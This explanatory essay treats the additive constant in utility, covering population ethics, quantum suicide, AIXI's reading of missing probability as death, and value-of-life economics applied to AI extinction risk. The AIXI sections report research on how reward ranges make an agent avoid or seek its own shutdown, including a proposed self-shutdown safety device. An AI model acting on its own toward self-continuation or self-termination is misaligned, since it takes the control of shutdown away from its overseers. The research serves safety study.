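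Thomas asks how someone who denies that existing is better for Jill than not existing could justify a rule that selects the certain life. If the coin lands heads, the certain life is worse for her, since it is worth 6 and the coin toss would have given her a life worth 10. If it lands tails, they can't say that a life worth 6 is better for her than no life. So nothing counts in favour of the certain life. This is similar to Fallenstein's complaint about the indifference rule, since the reasons for using the rule don't explain its zero. If we subtract 4 from the value of both lives, the coin toss scores 3 and the certain life 2.

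Thomas's intuition is that the coin toss is better for Jill. Naive updating implies the same, because given that she exists, a life worth 10 is better than a life worth 6. But applying the same reasoning behind the veil leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which Thomas thinks has very serious problems.

Some of those problems concern risk, and the veil handles them better than the usual average does. In one of Thomas's cases, a coin toss produces either 99 people at 10 or one person at −20. In another, it produces either 99 people at −20 or one person at 10. The first case is obviously better, but the expected average is −5 in both. The version that follows from the veil divides the expected total by the expected number of people, as naive updating does, which gives 9.7 for the first case and −19.7 for the second.

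One could also refuse to compare prospects that give a person different chances of existing. Thomas shows that two populations are then comparable only if they have the same expected size. The constant doesn't affect those comparisons, because the probability of existing behind the veil is the same for both populations. But this view gives no answer for most real choices. Thomas imagines a vitamin, taken in early pregnancy, that would give a child a very happy life instead of a mediocre one but lower its chance of being born from 95.01% to 95%. It seems obvious that one should take the vitamin for the child's sake, but on this view the two options can't be compared.

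### Choosing the critical level

Saying that 10 people with a utility of 5 each have a total of 50 assumes that zero means something, which the axioms of expected utility don't settle. Thomas notes that total and critical-level utilitarianism differ only if something other than these axioms determines which lives are good and which are bad, so that good lives get positive numbers.

Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, suggests that a life has positive welfare if and only if living it is better for the person than never existing. On this definition, a life at zero is exactly as good for a person as never existing, so their personal k is zero by construction. This is a legitimate full shift, because the other numbers measure how much better or worse each life is than non-existence. People who accept Parfit and Broome's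 argument can't use this definition. The economist Partha Dasgupta, for one, insists that his zero level of wellbeing doesn't come from a comparison with non-existence.

Even if everyone agreed on the personal k, a planner could use a different k. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish the level at which a life is as good for a person as never existing from the level at which adding that person leaves the world equally good. Broome's theory uses only the second level, so he can rank populations without claiming that existing is better for anyone than never existing.

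Planners have a reason to set k above zero. With k at zero, 600 people at a utility of 0.1 have a total of 60, which is better than the total of 50 for 10 people at 5. Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for the claim that for any population with wonderful lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If k is 2, each of the 600 people contributes −1.9, and the Repugnant Conclusion no longer follows. But adding someone at a utility of 1 now makes the world worse, even though their life is good for them and nobody else is affected.

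According to Arrhenius, Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson propose using a range of critical levels, from zero up to some positive level, instead of a single one. One population is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 2, neither 10 people at welfare level 5 nor 20 people at welfare level 3 is better, because the ranking reverses at a critical level of 1. With a range from 0 to 0.5, the 20 people are better. The theory allows some uncertainty about the critical level, but the result still depends on where the range ends.

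Peter Hammond derives classical utilitarianism from requirements on consistent decisions. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, Hammond (1988) treats population size as one of a decision's consequences. He thinks one could escape the Repugnant Conclusion by denying that people have an interest in the circumstances of their own birth, but that it is better to recognise that potential parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their families. The parents' interests then count against a very large population, so there is no need to raise the critical level.

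A planner's rankings can also determine the zero. Rusonik and Gilboa show that if a planner can rank populations of different sizes, and the rankings satisfy a few simple axioms, then the rankings follow a utilitarian formula with a unique zero that is the same for every individual. For example, if a critical-level utilitarian considers 10 people at utility 5 exactly as good as 20 people at utility 3, their critical level k must be 1.

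The choice of zero matters for policies that affect the risk of extinction. In later work, Hammond shows that, under certain assumptions, maximising expected total utility means weighting each future generation by its probability of existing. Suppose that one policy gives the next generation a 90% chance of existing, with lives worth 5 each, and a safer policy gives it a 99% chance, with lives worth 4.7. The safer policy scores about 4.65 for each potential person and the riskier one 4.5. If the planner had set the zero 4 points higher on the scale of wellbeing, the scores would be about 0.69 and 0.9, and the planner would choose the riskier policy.

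## Agents that can die

A planner choosing between Hammond's policies affects whether future people will ever exist. Someone deciding whether to cross a busy street for a $10 bill already exists, so the choice affects only whether they will still exist a minute later. In Fallenstein's notation, m is 1 whether or not they cross.

Updating on one's present existence therefore doesn't rule out futures in which one later dies. When an agent is about to cross a road, its evidence is compatible with both a safe crossing and a fatal accident, so both outcomes need a utility. Here d is the utility of dying, and k is the utility of worlds where the deciding observer doesn't exist. An agent that updates naively still needs a value for d, even though it doesn't need one for k.

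### Quantum suicide

A commenter on Fallenstein's argument suspected that the indifference rule would inevitably lead to quantum suicide. This thought experiment relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. In Max Tegmark's version, a quantum measurement determines whether a gun kills the experimenter. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) explains that each of the two resulting branches has half the weight of the original, but the experimenter has a living copy on only one of them. This may seem to imply that the experimenter should expect to survive every time. Someone who believed this could enter a quantum lottery and rig the gun to fire if they lost, expecting to win.

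Ten shots in a row leave the experimenter alive on branches with 1/1024 of the original weight. So suppose an agent can choose between a certain life worth 10 and a gamble that gives a 1 in 1000 chance of a life worth 100 and otherwise kills the agent.

| How the agent treats death | Gamble | Certain life | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the branches where it dies | 100 | 10 | gamble |
| Counts death as zero | 0.1 | 10 | certain life |
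| Counts death as zero, after subtracting 50 from both lives | 0.05 | −40 | gamble |

The first row is quantum suicide. The agent divides by its probability of surviving, just as naive updating divides by M, so a tiny chance of survival doesn't lower the expected utility it calculates.

As Fallenstein defined it, the indifference rule uses whatever d the agent's utility function contains. It doesn't divide by anything, and it doesn't count death as zero, because the observer considering the gamble exists in every world where the offer is made. The commenter's charge would apply only if m recorded whether the agent is still there after the gamble. In that case, as the second and third rows show, the agent turns the gamble down on one scale and accepts it on another. The rule therefore doesn't lead inexorably to quantum suicide, though it can if zero is chosen carelessly.

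On the original scale, the agent in the third row values death at 50, five times as much as the certain life. The break-even value of d is 9.9 / 0.999, or about 9.91, so the gamble makes sense only for someone who considers death at least about as good as the certain life.

Some philosophers have argued that many-worlds does commit people to the first row. Peter Lewis imagines being invited to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, where poison has a 50% chance of killing everyone inside. Anyone who declines risks an unpleasant but not life-threatening punishment. If only branches with survivors count, one should get into the box. David Lewis argued similarly that, on such theories, agents should never expect to die and needn't consider the risk of death.

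David Papineau denies that the theory has this implication, because one can ask what will happen next instead of what one will experience next, and expect the fatal branch as much as the other. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) treats guaranteed survival as a "No Death Rule" that would have to be added to quantum mechanics and that overrides its usual probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch, who supports many-worlds, also thinks that ignoring the branches without the decision-maker requires an additional assumption, and guesses that it is false.

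This seems right, and the case against the first row doesn't depend on physics. Even if nobody experiences the fatal branches, an agent can still have preferences about them. For example, a parent who dies on 999 branches out of 1000 can care about the children left behind on those branches.

### Missing probability as death

Somebody chose to count death as zero in the quantum example, but death also counts as zero in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, without anyone choosing that value.

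AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that predict the next percept. Some of these programs stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. The shortfall after a given history and action is

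L = 1 − the sum, over all possible percepts e, of the probability of e.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets L as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent in this model is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input, so the agent never acts again.

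They compare this with a more explicit model, in which death is a permanent state where the agent receives the same percept and reward forever. They prove that every policy has the same value in both models if the reward in the death state is zero. To value a policy, AIXI multiplies each possible future reward by its probability and adds the results. The missing probability isn't multiplied by any reward, so it adds nothing to the total, and the agent behaves as if d were zero.

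This makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the range of its rewards. No outcome is worse than death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and none is better if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided that rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such a fatal action whenever one is available.

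For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.6 at every step prefers living to dying if death is worth zero. If a programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, life is worth −0.4 per step and death is still worth zero, so the agent prefers to die. The programmer has made a partial shift by accident. If death were an explicit state, the programmer could subtract 1 from the death state's reward as well, and the agent would still prefer to live.

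Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An AI with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself into something dangerous. They add that an agent that wants to die poses its own risks, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to do so would be a hard design problem. The proposal would also fail if an engineer, for convenience, added a constant that made the rewards positive, because the agent would then avoid death instead of seeking it.

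### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops making predictions may simply be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of dying. They propose treating it as ignorance. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history, so the agent has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. The agent can choose between policies by judging each on its worst case, in which the missing probability goes to the continuations with the lowest rewards.

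If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of zero forever. Treating death as equivalent to this continuation gives each policy the same value as counting death as zero, although the zero now stands for the worst thing that could happen to a living agent.

The two readings differ if every reward is above zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so the weights sum to one. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky one, first with the original rewards and then with 1 subtracted from both.

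| | Rewards | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death counted as zero | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| Death counted as zero | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | risky |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | risky |

In the first row, the risky agent has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on, which gives 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. In the third row, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the risky agent is certain to get at least 1 and may get more.

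In the first two rows, adding a constant c to every reward raises a policy's value by c times the agent's expected time alive, with time weighted the same way as the rewards. This weighted time plays the same role as M in Fallenstein's problem. It is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one, so a large enough shift reverses the choice. In the last two rows, the missing probability always goes to some continuation, so both values change by exactly c.

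The worst-case rule is therefore unaffected by the additive constant, but only because it doesn't represent death. If the interaction in the example does kill the agent, following the third row means adopting a very dangerous policy on the assumption that the agent will go on collecting 1 per step. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance by itself doesn't justify pessimism. For designers who want to model death, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI so that a utility function can assign a value to every history that ends, as well as to those that go on forever. The designer then has to choose the utility of each way of dying.

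### Survival as evidence

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and Martin and colleagues show that its estimate of the danger falls the longer it lives. They compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, which has the same percepts in the same proportions but with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that the risky environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. The probability of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, in the risky environment and 100% in the safe one, so an agent that has survived that long favours the safe environment by about 8 to 1.

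The only evidence that could have raised the agent's estimate of its risk of death is its own death, which it can't observe. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of this risk on the path it actually follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk.

This doesn't mean that AIXI comes to consider itself indestructible, because it gains confidence only from dangers it has survived. They describe an agent that can either stay where it is, in perfect safety, or jump off a cliff to certain death. It never jumps, so it learns nothing about the cliff from surviving, and it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

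*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* makes a related distinction between expecting to survive a quantum gun and treating one's survival as evidence afterwards. Papineau rejects both, so he denies that surviving gives an experimenter evidence for many-worlds. AIXI's inference is better justified, because its two hypotheses give survival different probabilities. With a single shot of the quantum gun, the surviving branch has half the weight if many-worlds is true, and the chance of survival is 50% if it is false, so survival favours neither theory unless one adds something like the No Death Rule.

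### The price of a year of life

Economists use people's decisions about the risk of death to estimate how much better life is than death. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) ask how much a country should spend on health. In their simplest model, a person's lifetime utility is their life expectancy multiplied by u(c), the utility of a year in which they consume c. Utility after death is zero. The level of u therefore matters a great deal, a point Hall and Jones credit to Sherwin Rosen (1988). In many other economic models, adding a positive constant to u has no effect on choices, but in this one it makes a longer life more valuable relative to consumption.

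Suppose that being alive is worth b + ln c, where c is consumption, ln is the natural logarithm and b is a constant, and that death is worth 0. A dangerous job offers ln c = 1 with a 90% chance of survival. A safe job offers certain survival with ln c = 0.8, which is about 18% less consumption.

| | b = 0 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous job | 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 · 6 = 5.4 |
| Safe job | 0.8 | 5.8 |
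| Better choice | dangerous | safe |

The two jobs are equally good when b is 1. Leaving b out makes the choice depend on the unit of currency. Measuring consumption in cents instead of dollars adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to ln c, which is enough to make the safe job better.

Economists estimate b from what people will pay for safety. If someone with consumption c faces a small risk of death ε, the risk costs them ε · (b + ln c) in expected utility. Paying a small amount p to remove the risk costs them about p/c. If p is the most they would pay, the two costs are equal, so

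b + ln c = p / (ε · c).

If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies this figure to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live and puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. If this average is the unit of consumption, ln c is 0 and b is about 6.

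Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero a "free normalization", and it is one here, because b measures how much better life is than death. Choices that change how likely each state is can reveal b, just as they can reveal the utilities of Drèze's archer. But we can't infer k from b, since a person can dread death without minding the thought of never having been born.

Medical researchers value states of health the way the holiday traveller valued Bangkok, with death replacing Amsterdam and perfect health replacing Cardiff. If living with a condition is as good as a gamble with probability p of perfect health and probability 1 − p of death, the condition has a utility of p.

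Estimates of b are rough because estimates of what people will pay vary widely. Hall and Jones cite values between $2 million and $9 million for preventing one death. In their main model, a value of $3 million implies a b of 26.00, $4 million implies 34.35 and $5 million implies 42.70. Their units differ from those of the later paper, so 26 isn't comparable with 6. At $5 million, the model implies that the United States should have spent 28% of its resources on health in 2000, almost double what it spent.

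The constant is also central to their explanation of why health spending rises as countries get richer. A third car adds little to an already comfortable year, but an extra year of life still adds the full constant b. In a later working paper on economic growth, Jones found that under many common utility functions, including the logarithm, people who become rich enough put safety ahead of growth.

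*The A.I. Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to a technology that might kill everyone. Suppose that artificial intelligence raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. With logarithmic utility, society should use it until b + ln c reaches 10, the ratio of the two rates. Jones's estimate of 6 for b gives the third row of the table below, and the other rows use the same formula.

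| b | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 22,000-fold | 63% |
| 3 | 70 | about 1,100-fold | 50% |
| 6 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.7-fold | 10% |

If b is 10 or more, society shouldn't use the technology at all. The result also depends on the shape of the utility function. If a year of life is worth b − 1/c, with b set at 7 to match the same $250,000, Jones finds that society should stop using the technology after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

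Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the $10 million figure more directly. It implies that an average American would pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. He concludes that spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing A.I.'s existential risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing.

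An estimate of b from one group of people can give strange results for another. With utility b − 1/c and b at 7, a year of life has negative utility, and so is worse than death, for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700. A large part of the world's population lives on less than that, and few of them would say they would be better off dead. With the logarithm and b at 6, life becomes worse than death only below about $100 a year. Both formulas nevertheless give the same utility for the average American, whose choices determined b in each.
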